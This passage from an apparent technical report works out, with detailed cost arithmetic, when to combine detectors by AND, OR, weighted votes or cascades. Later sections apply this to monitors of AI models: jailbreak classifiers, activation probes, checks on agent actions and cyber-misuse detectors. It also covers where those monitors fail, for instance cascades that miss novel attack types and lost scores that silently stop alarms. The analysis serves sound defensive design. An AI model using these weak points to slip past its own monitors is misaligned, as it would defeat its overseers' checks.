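| Only A flags | 27% | 4.9% | 5.5 | 5.3% |
| Only B flags | 7% | 1.9% | 3.7 | 3.6% |
| Neither flags | 3% | 93.1% | 0.03 | 0.03% |

If a missed error is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an item is worth flagging when its chance of being an error is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. At a base rate of 1%, the items above this threshold are those that both detectors flag and those that only A flags. These are all the items that A flags, so the best rule is to use A and ignore B.

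As errors become more common, 1/k falls and the outcomes pass the cut-off one at a time:

| Cheapest rule | TPR | FPR | k | Base rate if cost ratio is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | below 0.0016 | below 0.008% |
| AND | 0.63 | 0.001 | 0.0016–0.18 | 0.008–0.9% |
| A alone | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.18–0.27 | 0.9–1.3% |
| OR | 0.97 | 0.069 | 0.27–31 | 1.3–61% |
| Flag everything | 1 | 1 | above 31 | above 61% |

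Using B alone is never the cheapest choice. If the detectors couldn't be combined, B would be cheapest at base rates between 0.14% and 0.74%, but requiring both detectors to agree (AND) is cheaper throughout that range.

The next table gives the expected cost of mistakes per 10,000 items, in units of one false alarm.

| Base rate | No detector | B alone | AND | A alone | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
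| 0.1% | 200 | 260 | 84 | 520 | 695 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 499 | 380 | 598 | 717 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 798 | 750 | 695 | 743 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 3,190 | 3,710 | 1,475 | 956 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 12,160 | 14,808 | 4,400 | 1,752 |

At a base rate of 0.1%, neither detector is worth using on its own, but requiring both to agree cuts the expected loss from mistakes by more than half. Around 1%, requiring agreement, using detector A alone, and acting on either alarm all lead to about the same loss. At 5%, requiring agreement leads to almost four times the loss of acting on either alarm.

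### What independence guarantees

The sequence in the example, from AND to one detector to OR, holds for any two independent detectors that are better than chance. Barreno and colleagues prove a more general result (Theorem 2) for any number of detectors that are independent in this sense and each have a TPR above their FPR. The AND and OR rules then both lie strictly above the convex hull of the separate detectors, and both are on the best possible ROC curve.

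Every alarm raises the likelihood ratio and every silence lowers it, so the ratio is always highest when all the detectors flag and lowest when none does. If errors are rare enough, only unanimous alarms are worth acting on, and if errors are common enough, only items that no detector flags are worth passing.

Between AND and OR, the operator follows whichever detector should win a disagreement. In the example that is A, even though B's alarms are more reliable (TPR/FPR is 35 for B and 18 for A). A misses only 10% of errors, so its silence is stronger evidence that an item is correct. The comparison depends on the odds ratio of each detector,

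$$\frac{\mathrm{TPR}/(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{\mathrm{FPR}/(1-\mathrm{FPR})}$$

which is 171 for A and 114 for B.

If the two odds ratios are equal, as they are when the detectors have identical rates, there is no range in which a single detector is best, and the operator should go straight from AND to OR. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, prove that two independent detectors with the same rates can't catch more errors than one of them does at the same false positive rate. In ROC space, the single detector lies halfway between AND and OR, so choosing between the two rules by coin toss performs the same as using one detector.

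With three or more identical detectors, the operator can improve both rates at once. Thomopoulos and colleagues give the example of four sensors, each with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. Flagging an item when at least two sensors flag it raises the TPR to 0.9995 and lowers the FPR to 0.014. Combining only two detectors mainly lets the operator reach a much lower FPR or a much higher TPR than either detector has alone.

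### A weighted vote with the base rate in its threshold

With many independent detectors, the operator doesn't need to list every outcome. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, showed how to combine the yes-or-no decisions of several sensors, and their rule amounts to a weighted vote. Taking logarithms turns the product of likelihood ratios into a sum:

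$$\sum_{\text{flagging}} \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}_i}{\mathrm{FPR}_i} \;-\; \sum_{\text{silent}} \ln\frac{1-\mathrm{FPR}_i}{1-\mathrm{TPR}_i} \;>\; \ln\frac{1}{k}$$

Each detector adds to the score if it flags the item and subtracts from it otherwise. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the right-hand side is the logarithm of the odds against an error. If one is worse than the other, it is the logarithm of 1/k.

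In the example, an alarm from A adds 2.89 to an item's score and an alarm from B adds 3.56, while no alarm from A subtracts 2.25 and no alarm from B subtracts 1.18. An item that only A flags scores 1.71, and one that only B flags scores 1.30. At a base rate of 1% and a cost ratio of 20, the threshold is 1.60, so an alarm from A alone is enough but an alarm from B alone is not. At a base rate of 5%, the threshold falls to −0.05 and an alarm from either detector is enough.

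The weights depend only on the detectors, so an operator can keep them and change just the threshold when the base rate changes. A threshold of zero is right when errors and correct items are equally common and equally costly to get wrong, and here it gives the OR rule. If the operator leaves the threshold at zero when the base rate is 0.5% and the cost ratio is 20, the cost is nearly twice that of the AND rule.

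Thomopoulos and colleagues point out that a rule of this kind requires either knowing the exact base rate or assuming that errors and correct items are equally common. They instead set an acceptable false positive rate and catch as many errors as possible within it. The operator then doesn't need to estimate the base rate, but this method fixes a single point on the ROC curve, which minimizes loss only for some values of k.

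The rule also needs each detector's TPR and FPR. *Adaptive decision fusion for unequiprobable sources* notes that these "are not readily available in practice" and describes a system that estimates them by treating the combined decision as the truth. But if the detectors tend to miss the same errors, the system would count those errors as correct items.

A vote also loses information, because a flag counts the same whether the detector's score was just above the threshold or far above it. Thomopoulos and colleagues compare the vote among their four sensors with a test that uses the sensors' raw measurements. The test achieves an FPR of 0.001 with a TPR of 0.9998, while the vote has an FPR of 0.014 and a TPR of 0.9995. An operator whose detectors give scores should therefore consider combining the scores, or at least trying several thresholds for each detector.

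### When detectors make the same mistakes

It is a strong assumption that the two detectors err independently. If a fabricated reference is subtle enough for one checker to miss, the other may well miss it too, and both may wrongly flag a genuine paper because it is obscure.

Suppose that A and B keep their individual TPRs and FPRs but tend to miss the same errors, so that 7% of errors, instead of 3%, get past both. The OR rule's TPR then falls from 0.97 to 0.93, while its FPR stays at 0.069. Of every hundred errors, B now catches three that A misses, instead of seven, but adds just as many false alarms as before. The base rate above which OR is better than A therefore rises from 1.3% to 3.1%. In the extreme case, where B misses everything that A misses, OR catches no more errors than A alone and raises more false alarms.

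Shared false alarms mainly harm AND. Suppose half of B's false alarms are on items that A also flags. AND's FPR then rises from 0.1% to 1%, and at a base rate of 0.5%, its precision falls from 76% to 24%.

| | AND is cheapest | One detector is cheapest | OR is cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.008–0.9% | A, 0.9–1.3% | 1.3–61% |
| Shared misses | 0.007–1.1% | A, 1.1–3.1% | 3.1–40% |
| Shared false alarms | 0.08–0.71% | B, 0.71–0.74% | 0.74–61% |
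| Both | 0.07–0.9% | A, 0.9–1.6% | 1.6–40% |

The ranges in the table are base rates at a cost ratio of 20. Both kinds of overlap correspond to a correlation of about 0.29, where 0 means independent. A correlation of that size lowers OR's TPR by four percentage points but multiplies AND's FPR by ten, because that FPR was tiny to begin with. Overlap can also help. Shared misses raise AND's TPR from 0.63 to 0.67, and shared false alarms lower OR's FPR from 0.069 to 0.06, which makes OR worthwhile at a lower base rate.

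When two detectors depend on each other in a more complicated way, the best set of rules may include neither AND nor OR. Barreno and colleagues construct a case where one detector has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2, and the other is barely better than chance, with a TPR of 0.425 and an FPR of 0.4.

| Outcome | Share of errors | Share of correct items | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the better detector flags | 37.5% | 10% | 3.75 |
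| Both flag | 32.5% | 10% | 3.25 |
| Neither flags | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Only the weaker detector flags | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

Here the weaker detector is slightly better than guessing on its own, but whatever the better detector does, an item is more likely to be an error when the weaker one does not flag it. As k rises, the best rule changes from flagging items that only the better detector flags, to flagging everything the better detector flags, to flagging everything except the items that only the weaker detector flags.

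In a second constructed case, the best rule for middling values of k is to flag an item when both detectors raise an alarm or neither does. A weighted vote with positive weights can't produce either pattern, since AND and OR are always among its rules. These distributions are artificial, and real detectors that are each far better than chance probably seldom behave this way. But these examples show why an operator should count the joint outcomes before choosing a rule.

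Combining two thresholds on one detector's scores achieves nothing, because every item that passes the stricter threshold also passes the looser one. AND therefore gives the same results as the stricter threshold, and OR gives the same results as the looser one. Barreno and colleagues prove that the ordinary convex hull is the best possible curve in such cases, as long as the likelihood ratios rise with each stricter threshold.

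### Estimating the overlap

Two detectors' separate rates aren't enough to work out how much their mistakes overlap. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were independent, then by HALLMARK's figures, requiring both to flag a reference would give a TPR of 0.43 and an FPR of 0.008. At a base rate of 2%, about 53% of flags would then be correct. But if Opus also flagged every genuine reference that Gemini wrongly flags, precision could be no higher than Gemini's alone, about 16%.

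The simplest remedy is to run both detectors on the same labelled items and count how often each outcome occurs, separately for errors and for correct items. But the most important outcomes can be very rare. In the example with A and B, both detectors flag one correct item in a thousand, so a test set with 500 correct items would more likely than not contain none that both flag. Finding none would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, six times the actual rate. Barreno and colleagues had this problem when combining five classifiers, which have 32 possible outcomes, on four public datasets. They found that treating zero counts as a special case worked better than the usual correction of adding one to every count. The number of outcomes doubles with each added detector, so counting is practical for a handful of detectors but not for dozens.

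*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* (1992) extends the weighted vote by adding terms for the correlations between detectors. When all the correlations are zero, the rule reduces to Chair and Varshney's. Two detectors require only one correlation for errors and one for correct items. Larger groups also require terms for how three or more detectors vary together.

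### Overlap between detectors of AI-written text

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured this overlap on an unusually large scale. To estimate what share of web pages contain AI-generated text, they used a statistical model that assumed two detectors, Open Pangram and Binoculars-Falcon, were independent. Open Pangram is a language model trained on labelled examples, while Binoculars-Falcon has had no such training and measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models.

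To study false alarms, the researchers used 1.77 million English and bilingual pages collected before 2022, when the web contained very little AI-generated text. If the detectors' false alarms were independent, both detectors would have flagged about 5,422 of these pages. Both flagged 5,278, so the correlation between their false alarms was almost exactly zero.

Each detector was more likely to miss a text if the other missed it too. On RAID, a benchmark of AI-generated text, each caught about 72% of texts, and the correlation between their misses was 0.27. On two other benchmarks it was 0.18 and 0.48. Correlation on RAID hardly changed when the researchers compared texts of similar length.

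So for this pair, AND keeps its full advantage, but OR loses some of its own. AND would wrongly flag 0.3% of the older pages, compared with about 3% for Binoculars alone. On RAID, OR would catch 87% of AI-generated texts, compared with 92% if the misses were independent, while AND would catch 58% instead of 52%. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, these figures favor AND over Binoculars alone up to a base rate of about 15%. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of pages with AI-generated text rose from near zero before 2022 to about 24% by August 2026, so an operator who was right to require agreement a few years ago might now do better without it. The comparison is rough because it combines false positive rates from real web pages with true positive rates from a benchmark that consists largely of text from 2023-era models.

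The near-zero correlation between the detectors' false alarms may also hide some overlap among pages of similar length. On the older English-only pages, Open Pangram raised more false alarms than Binoculars on long texts (5.9% against 1.3%) and fewer on short ones (3.7% against 6.9%). This difference reduces the number of pages that both flag, so the detectors could agree slightly more often than chance among pages of the same length and still look independent overall.

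Detectors with a common origin are more likely to miss the same texts. Pangram 4 is a commercial detector from the developer of Open Pangram. The two detectors' misses had a correlation of 0.43 on RAID and 0.56 on texts that people had written together with a language model. On RAID, Pangram 4 missed 36% of the texts that Open Pangram missed but only 4% of the texts that Open Pangram caught. The researchers left Pangram 4 out of their model because including it would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

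### An ensemble that loses to one of its members

More elaborate combinations can also go wrong when errors are rare. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) evaluated their own system for detecting AI-generated images, which combines five scores from three detectors using a small machine-learning model trained on other images. On a test set of 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic faces, the combined system and its best single member were both 94.7% accurate. At a base rate of 1%, however, the single member's precision would be 56.5% and the combined system's only 12.8%.

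The combined system caught 960 synthetic faces and wrongly flagged 66 real ones, while the single member caught 901 and wrongly flagged 7. Combining therefore added 59 catches and 59 false alarms, or one false alarm per extra catch when half the images are synthetic. At a base rate of 1%, there would be 99 false alarms per extra catch, so combining is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 99 times as harmful as a false alarm. Both systems flagged an image when its score reached 0.5, which is a reasonable threshold for a balanced test set. As with the weighted vote, the threshold should be higher when the base rate is lower.

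Singh and colleagues also tried taking the highest of the five scores, which works like an OR rule because one high score is enough to flag an image. Accuracy dropped to 71.9%, since one of the detectors alone wrongly flagged 396 of the 1,000 real faces. An OR rule's false positive rate is always at least as high as that of the detector with the most false positives, so adding one detector that often flags real images can make the combination much less accurate.

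These data are weak evidence of how well the detectors work. The real and synthetic faces had different JPEG compression settings, which the detectors could have used to tell them apart, and on a second set of 80 screenshots the researchers couldn't distinguish any detector's performance from chance. The arithmetic about base rates doesn't depend on these results.

The system also handled missing scores badly, which is a risk for any combination of detectors. Three of its five scores come from versions of the same detector and share a processing step, so an input that breaks one breaks all three. When the researchers supplied a single-pixel image, four scores were missing and the remaining detector judged the image to be real, but the combined system gave a 99.85% probability that it was AI-generated. An earlier version had recorded every failure as a score of zero, meaning "certainly real".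 In an AND rule, recording failures this way would stop all alarms without anyone noticing. The researchers' remedy is to give no verdict unless detectors of at least two different designs have returned a score.

### HIV tests and the 5% threshold

HIV testing is a long-standing example of adjusting a combination rule to the base rate. Health workers diagnose HIV only after several consecutive tests are reactive, which is an AND rule. According to its *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023), the World Health Organization used to recommend two reactive tests in countries where more than 5% of people had HIV and three where fewer did. In 2019 it recommended three everywhere, because the share of positive results among people tested had fallen below 5% in most testing services.

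WHO publishes modelled results for 100,000 people tested:

| Share who have HIV | False diagnoses, two tests | False diagnoses, three tests | Missed infections, two tests | Missed infections, three tests | Precision, two tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 0.9 | 100 | 120 | 99.6% |
| 5% | 45 | 0.9 | 50 | 60 | 99.1% |
| 1% | 47 | 1.0 | 10 | 12 | 95.4% |
| 0.5% | 48 | 1.0 | 5 | 6 | 91.2% |

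WHO requires a precision of at least 99%, and at 5% the two-test strategy only just meets that standard. With three tests, precision is at least 99.8% in every row.

Requiring a third reactive test also means missing more infections. On the same figures, it prevents about two false diagnoses for each additional infection missed when 10% of those tested have HIV, between four and five when 5% do, and about 23 when 1% do. WHO doesn't justify its rule by weighing these two harms, but a country that did would also have more reason to require the third test as HIV became rarer among the people it tested.

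WHO advises countries to run a study before buying tests, to find products that share as few false reactions as possible. A third test that reacts to the same uninfected people as the first two would add little. WHO also advises against using a third test as a tiebreaker when the first two disagree, which would change the rule from "all must react" to "two out of three". In one study it cites, tiebreakers accounted for 123 of 129 false positive results.

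## Running costs, cascades and limited review time

The expected costs so far cover only mistakes. An operator also pays to run a detector on every item and to deal with the errors it finds. If running the detector costs r per item and handling a true alarm costs c_TP, the expected cost per item is

$$r + p\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,c_{FN} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}\,c_{FP} + p\,\mathrm{TPR}\,c_{TP}$$

### Handling true alarms

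The two terms that concern errors add up to

$$p\,c_{TP} + p\,(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,(c_{FN}-c_{TP})$$

The first part is the same for every configuration, so it can't affect the ranking. The second is the earlier cost of misses with c_FN replaced by c_FN − c_TP. A caught error still costs c_TP to deal with, so missing it adds only the difference. Provost and Fawcett allow for this by counting "benefits not realized" as part of the cost of a mistake.

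Suppose a missed citation error costs as much as ten false alarms, and a true alarm takes a reviewer as long as a false one. Counting the time spent on true alarms lowers the cost ratio from 10 to 9 and raises the base rate at which Opus overtakes Gemini from 2.4% to 2.6%. At a base rate of 20%, Sonnet's cost per 10,000 references rises by 62%, from the equivalent of 2,968 false alarms to 4,800, but the ranking of the six options doesn't change.

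The ranking changes more when true alarms take much longer to handle than false ones. If a true alarm costs as much as eight false ones, the cost ratio falls from 10 to 2, and Opus overtakes Gemini only once the error rate reaches 10.8%. If dealing with an error costs more than leaving it alone, flagging nothing is cheapest.

### Why running costs need amounts and not just ratios

Dividing the expected cost by (1 − p)c_FP used to leave only k and the detector's two rates. With a running cost, it leaves

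$$k\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}) + \mathrm{FPR} + \frac{r}{(1-p)\,c_{FP}}$$

The last term depends on the base rate and on what a false alarm costs in money, so two situations with the same k can have different best detectors. For example, a base rate of 2% with a cost ratio of 50 and a base rate of 9.3% with a cost ratio of 10 both give a k of about 1.02. If a miss costs $100, a false alarm costs $2 in the first case and $10 in the second. Using Opus instead of Gemini then saves 66 cents per reference in the first case and $3.06 in the second. If Opus cost $1 more per reference to run (an exaggerated figure), it would be worth using only in the second case.

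But if the ratio were 10 because a miss cost $20 and a false alarm still cost $2, the saving would be 61 cents, much as in the first case. So k remains a good guide when errors are rare and the cost of a false alarm is fixed. Otherwise the operator has to vary the base rate and the two costs separately. If configuration B catches more errors than A, raises more false alarms and costs Δr more to run, the switch point is

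$$p^* = \frac{(\mathrm{FPR}_B-\mathrm{FPR}_A)\,c_{FP} + \Delta r}{(\mathrm{TPR}_B-\mathrm{TPR}_A)\,c_{FN} + (\mathrm{FPR}_B-\mathrm{FPR}_A)\,c_{FP}}$$

Even a perfect detector costs more than it saves when the base rate of errors, p, is below r/c_FN, where r is the cost of running a check and c_FN is the cost of missing an error. If a check costs ten cents and a missed error costs $100, that threshold is 0.1%.

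A configuration below the convex hull can be the best choice if it is cheap enough to run. For example, at a base rate of 2% and a cost ratio of 10, the simple DOI checker's mistakes are equivalent to 1,985 false alarms per 10,000 references, compared with 1,538 for Gemini and 2,000 for flagging nothing. If a false alarm costs $2, the DOI checker would be a better choice than Gemini once Gemini cost about nine cents more per reference to run.

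Screening ten million web requests a day for attacks would cost about $93,000 a year with Jev and about $614,000 with Clef, two hosted models priced in *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026). Screening a language model's traffic with a second, equally capable model could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI nevertheless monitors all tool use by its deployed Astra model, and this monitoring uses significant compute, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

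### How a cascade works

A cascade saves money by running the expensive detector on only some of the items. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds:

1. The cheap detector scores every item.
2. Items that score at or below the lower threshold pass as correct.
3. Items that score at or above the upper threshold are flagged.
4. The expensive detector judges the items in between.

Many cascades have no upper threshold, so every item the first stage marks as suspicious goes to the second. For example, Anthropic uses a classifier to check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, and reasons at length only if that verdict is to block. If the second stage's verdict is final, this kind of cascade flags the same items as the AND rule but costs less to run.

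Let a_E be the share of errors that the first stage flags outright and m_E the share that it passes on, and let a_C and m_C be the same shares for correct items. Let t and f be the second stage's TPR and FPR on the items it receives. These may be worse than its usual rates, because the first stage keeps the easy items. Then

$$\mathrm{TPR} = a_E + m_E\,t \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FPR} = a_C + m_C\,f$$

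The share of all items passed on, s, and the running cost per item are

$$s = p\,m_E + (1-p)\,m_C \qquad\qquad r = r_1 + s\,r_2$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the costs of running each stage on one item. A cascade is cheaper to run than the second stage alone as long as s is below 1 − r₁/r₂.

The running-cost formula fits measured times well. *CT0* (2026), which describes a model for security work, reports average times per case, in milliseconds, for three cascades:

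| Task | Share passed on | First stage alone | Second stage alone | Cascade, from formula | Cascade, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.7% | 61 | 635 | 65 | 65 |
| Risky agent actions | 8.9% | 81 | 568 | 132 | 133 |
| Java code review | 35.5% | 111 | 616 | 329 | 335 |

The formula also shows which stage to make cheaper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that guards Claude against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards). The cascade's first stage costs about a third as much as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore costs about 43% as much as running the second stage on everything, and the first stage accounts for 77% of that. The researchers then replaced the first stage with a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations (internal numerical states) that the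 guarded model computes anyway. This brought r₁ close to zero, and with 5.5% of traffic passed on, the new cascade cost about an eighth as much as the old one.

### How the share passed on depends on the base rate

The share passed on can also be written as

$$s = m_C + p\,(m_E - m_C)$$

The value of s equals m_C when there are no errors and rises with the base rate, provided that the first stage passes on errors more often than correct items. When errors are rare, s is close to m_C, and the second stage spends most of its time on correct items.

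Kisielewicz and colleagues projected this load for a service that receives ten million requests a day, including 10,000 attacks of a type that the first stage's training and settings did not cover. With Jev as the first stage, 60,507 requests a day would go to the second, and at least five in six of them would be harmless. ModernBERT, a small model trained on other types of attack, would pass on 99,261 requests a day and miss 6,509 of the attacks, compared with 248 for Jev. However, Jev would raise 30,969 false alarms a day without consulting the second stage, compared with 2,664 for ModernBERT. If the second stage recognises every attack it receives and costs nothing to run, Jev is the better first stage when a missed attack is worse than about 4.5 false alarms.

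### A cascade that wins only when errors are rare

In this invented example, a miss costs $100 and a false alarm $2. An expensive detector costs ten cents per item, with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 2%. A cheap detector costs a tenth of a cent and sorts items as follows:

| | Passed as correct | Sent to the expensive detector | Flagged outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Correct items | 89% | 10% | 1% |

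The expensive detector catches 95% of the errors it receives and wrongly flags 10% of the correct items it receives, which are harder than average. The cascade's TPR is therefore 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.95, or 87%, and its FPR is 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.10, or 2%. The cascade raises as many false alarms as the expensive detector alone but catches eight fewer of every 100 errors. The next table gives the total cost per 10,000 items.

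| Base rate | Share passed on | Flag nothing | Expensive detector on everything | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.05% | $1,000 | $1,450 | $640 |
| 1% | 10.5% | $10,000 | $1,896 | $1,811 |
| 2% | 11% | $20,000 | $2,392 | $3,112 |
| 5% | 12.5% | $50,000 | $3,880 | $7,015 |
| 20% | 20% | $200,000 | $11,320 | $26,530 |

The cascade saves nearly $890 in running costs when errors are rare, but its extra misses cost $800 for each percentage point of the base rate. The two options therefore cost the same at a base rate of about 1.1%. The growing share passed on has little effect on this comparison, since even at 20% it adds only about $100 to the cascade's bill.

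An operator can do better by moving the lower threshold when the base rate changes. If q is the chance that an item is an error, sending it to the second stage is better than passing it as correct when

$$q\,t\,c_{FN} > r_2 + (1-q)\,f\,c_{FP}$$

Suppose the expensive detector wrongly flags about 1% of the correct items that the cheap one clears. A cleared item is then worth sending to the expensive detector if its chance of being an error is above about 0.13%. At a base rate of 1%, errors make up 0.11% of the cleared items, so it is reasonable to leave the cleared items unchecked. At a base rate of 2%, errors make up 0.23%, so checking all the cleared items would be worthwhile.

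### When the first stage discards too much

A cascade depends on how well its lightweight first-stage detector ranks items, because the second stage can't recover an error that the first has cleared. *WebOverlay* (2026) tested lightweight first-stage detectors for a model that finds pop-up overlays on web pages. Sending half as many pages to the main model lost roughly a third of the true overlays, and the paper recommends running that model on every page when missing an overlay matters.

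The first stage of a cascade can also work well on familiar errors and badly on new ones. Kisielewicz and colleagues put cheaper detectors in front of Jev and passed on the 20% of traffic that looked most suspicious. On a type of attack absent from the first stage's training, Jev alone caught 99%, while the cascade caught 79% with ModernBERT in front and 19% with a simpler model based on short strings of text. With a standard set of hand-written rules in front, the cascade caught 97% of these attacks but only 73% of attacks exploiting recently discovered flaws, compared with 98% for Jev alone.

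A cascade can also be more accurate than its expensive stage alone if the two detectors make different mistakes. Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Running Flash on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error than running it on all of them, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The prompts passed to Flash were presumably shorter than average, because otherwise the cost would have fallen only about twelvefold. The error bars are wide, and the error measure weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses. That weighting suits a service where attacks are rare, but the result might not hold where they are common.

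### Probes with and without a second stage

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues studied an earlier cascade of this kind. Their probe used the activations of Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. They sent a fixed percentage of conversations, those with probe scores nearest the median, to a second language model and averaged the two scores. Sending 40% to a finetuned Llama-3.1-8B matched the AUC of running that model on every conversation. The probe needs about a millionth as much computation as the 8B model, so the cascade cut the computation needed for monitoring by a factor of about 2.5.

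Choosing the conversations that score near the median suits these test sets because half of their conversations are high-stakes. The median then tends to fall between the two groups, where the probe is least certain. If only 1% were high-stakes, the median would be the score of a typical low-stakes conversation, and the second model would review conversations that are almost certainly harmless. McKenzie and colleagues also advise against using the method in deployment, but their reason is that a real monitor would send the second model the conversations that look high-stakes.

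At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language model caught 55%. The language model is therefore the better choice at any base rate if running costs are ignored. Otherwise, it is worth paying for only if catching the extra 12 percentage points saves more than the model costs to run. If each miss costs $100, the extra detections save an average of 12 cents per conversation at a base rate of 1%, and 1.2 cents at 0.1%.

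A newer probe does better than language models on some tests, which weakens the case for a second stage. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on more than a million labelled passages from AI agents' sessions. The probe runs continuously on Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The researchers compared the probe with three language models, including Kimi K3, at thresholds meant to flag at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions.

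| Detector and setting | TPR on passages | FPR on passages |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 1% | 65.0% | 1.59% |
| Probe, 5% | 93.1% | 10.83% |
| Kimi K3, 1% | 27.7% | 0.85% |
| Kimi K3, 5% | 72.7% | 7.21% |

At the 5% setting, the probe catches more harmful passages than Kimi but raises more false alarms, so neither is better on both measures. However, both of Kimi's points and those of the other two language models lie below the convex hull of the probe's two points. On these figures, none of the three language models would have the lowest total cost at any base rate, even if it were free to run.

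The comparison favours the probe in one respect, because the same automated procedure produced its training labels and the test labels. The gap also nearly disappears when results are counted by whole session. At the 5% setting, the probe catches 94.1% of harmful sessions with an FPR of 5.4%, and Kimi catches 92.6% with an FPR of 5.9%. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi 0.03%. The two methods processed those sessions differently, but this difference in false positives would matter to an operator whose traffic is mostly ordinary coding.

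Running the probe takes little compute, at about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 208 billion for each token Kimi processes afresh. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared one of the model's four GPUs and by 0.6% when it had a fifth to itself. However, adding the fifth GPU reduces output per GPU by about 20%.

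### When reviewers can't open every alert

The number of alerts per item, p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, rises with the base rate p for any detector better than chance. Under the cost formula, the best configuration is more sensitive when errors are more common, but reviewers may already be too busy to handle the extra alerts.

Provost and Fawcett treat this as a problem of workforce utilization. If reviewers can handle K cases, the aim is to catch as many errors as possible subject to

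$$\mathrm{TPR}\times\text{errors} + \mathrm{FPR}\times\text{correct items} \le K$$

In ROC space, this limit is a downward-sloping line, and the best point is where it crosses the convex hull. The crossing usually falls between two corners, so the operator has to alternate at random between the configurations at those corners. Provost and Fawcett also consider ranking items by score and working down the list, but the best ranking still depends on how far down the reviewers get.

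Suppose that a conference has 10,000 references to check, its reviewers can open 1,700 flags, and a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms. At a base rate of 2%, Opus is the best of the separate citation checkers by the cost formula, and its 1,690 flags are within the limit. At 5%, the slightly more sensitive Sonnet is best, but it would raise 1,987 flags. Even Opus would raise 1,916, so the organisers have to give some of the references to the less sensitive Gemini.

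| Base rate | Flags if Opus checks everything | Share Opus can check | Errors caught | Errors missed | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,690 | 100% | 181 | 19 | 91% |
| 5% | 1,916 | 82% | 414 | 86 | 83% |
| 10% | 2,292 | 57% | 720 | 280 | 72% |
| 20% | 3,044 | 21% | 1,129 | 871 | 56% |

As the base rate rises from 2% to 20%, the share of opened flags that are correct rises from 11% to 66%, so reviewers find more errors. But the share of errors that get through also rises, from 9% to 44%. These figures assume that reviewers recognise every error they open.

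More submissions have the same effect as a higher base rate. With 20,000 references and a base rate of 2%, Opus could check only about a quarter of them. A more precise detector would help up to a point. HALLMARK's cascade would raise only about 850 flags per 10,000 references at a base rate of 5%. But at 20%, those 10,000 references would contain 2,000 errors, so even a perfect detector would overfill the queue.

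The same arithmetic gives the value of more review time. At a base rate of 5%, time to review one more flag lets Opus check slightly more references, which on average adds 0.18 caught errors and 0.82 false alarms. With a cost ratio of 20, the net benefit is 0.18 × 20 − 0.82, or about 2.8 times the cost of a false alarm. At a base rate of 20%, it is about 9.7 times that cost. If a false alarm costs $2, the organisers should be willing to pay up to about $5.50 for each extra review at the 5% base rate and $19 at the 20% rate.

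## A published case: monitors for name errors in GPT-2

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, measured two monitors for a small language model and combined them by the AND and OR rules. He or she then assigned a cost to each kind of mistake and looked for the lowest-cost configuration at several base rates. The paper reports enough numbers to check most of its conclusions. The main cost figure holds up, but some of the conclusions about AND and OR don't. The tests also appear to have measured how well the monitors recognise a name rather than how well they catch mistakes.

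### The task and the two monitors

The model is GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. Its task, called indirect object identification, is to say who receives an object. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out which parts of GPT-2 small perform this task. They chose it partly because a simple procedure gives the answer: list the names, drop any name that appears twice and output the remaining one.

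Munigety's first monitor reads GPT-2 small's activations, the 768 numbers that each layer produces at each word. Each number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert these numbers into a longer list, in which most entries are zero, and to rebuild the original numbers from that list. The entries are called features, and people can often recognise what makes a feature active.

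Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on 2,000 prompts that used 16 first names, seven places and seven objects. Each name had at least one feature that was very active (30 to 52 on average) when that name was the right answer and much less active (0 to 7) when it was the other name in the sentence. The monitor raises a flag when the activity of such a feature passes a threshold.

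The second monitor is a hand-written rule that finds the name that appears twice and picks the other name. Wang and colleagues describe the same procedure, so the rule can't make a mistake on sentences of the expected form.

### The scenario and its result

Munigety describes a hypothetical customer-service system in which a language model drafts replies. Occasionally the model confuses two people in a customer's message and addresses the draft to the wrong one. A senior agent reviews each draft that the monitor flags.

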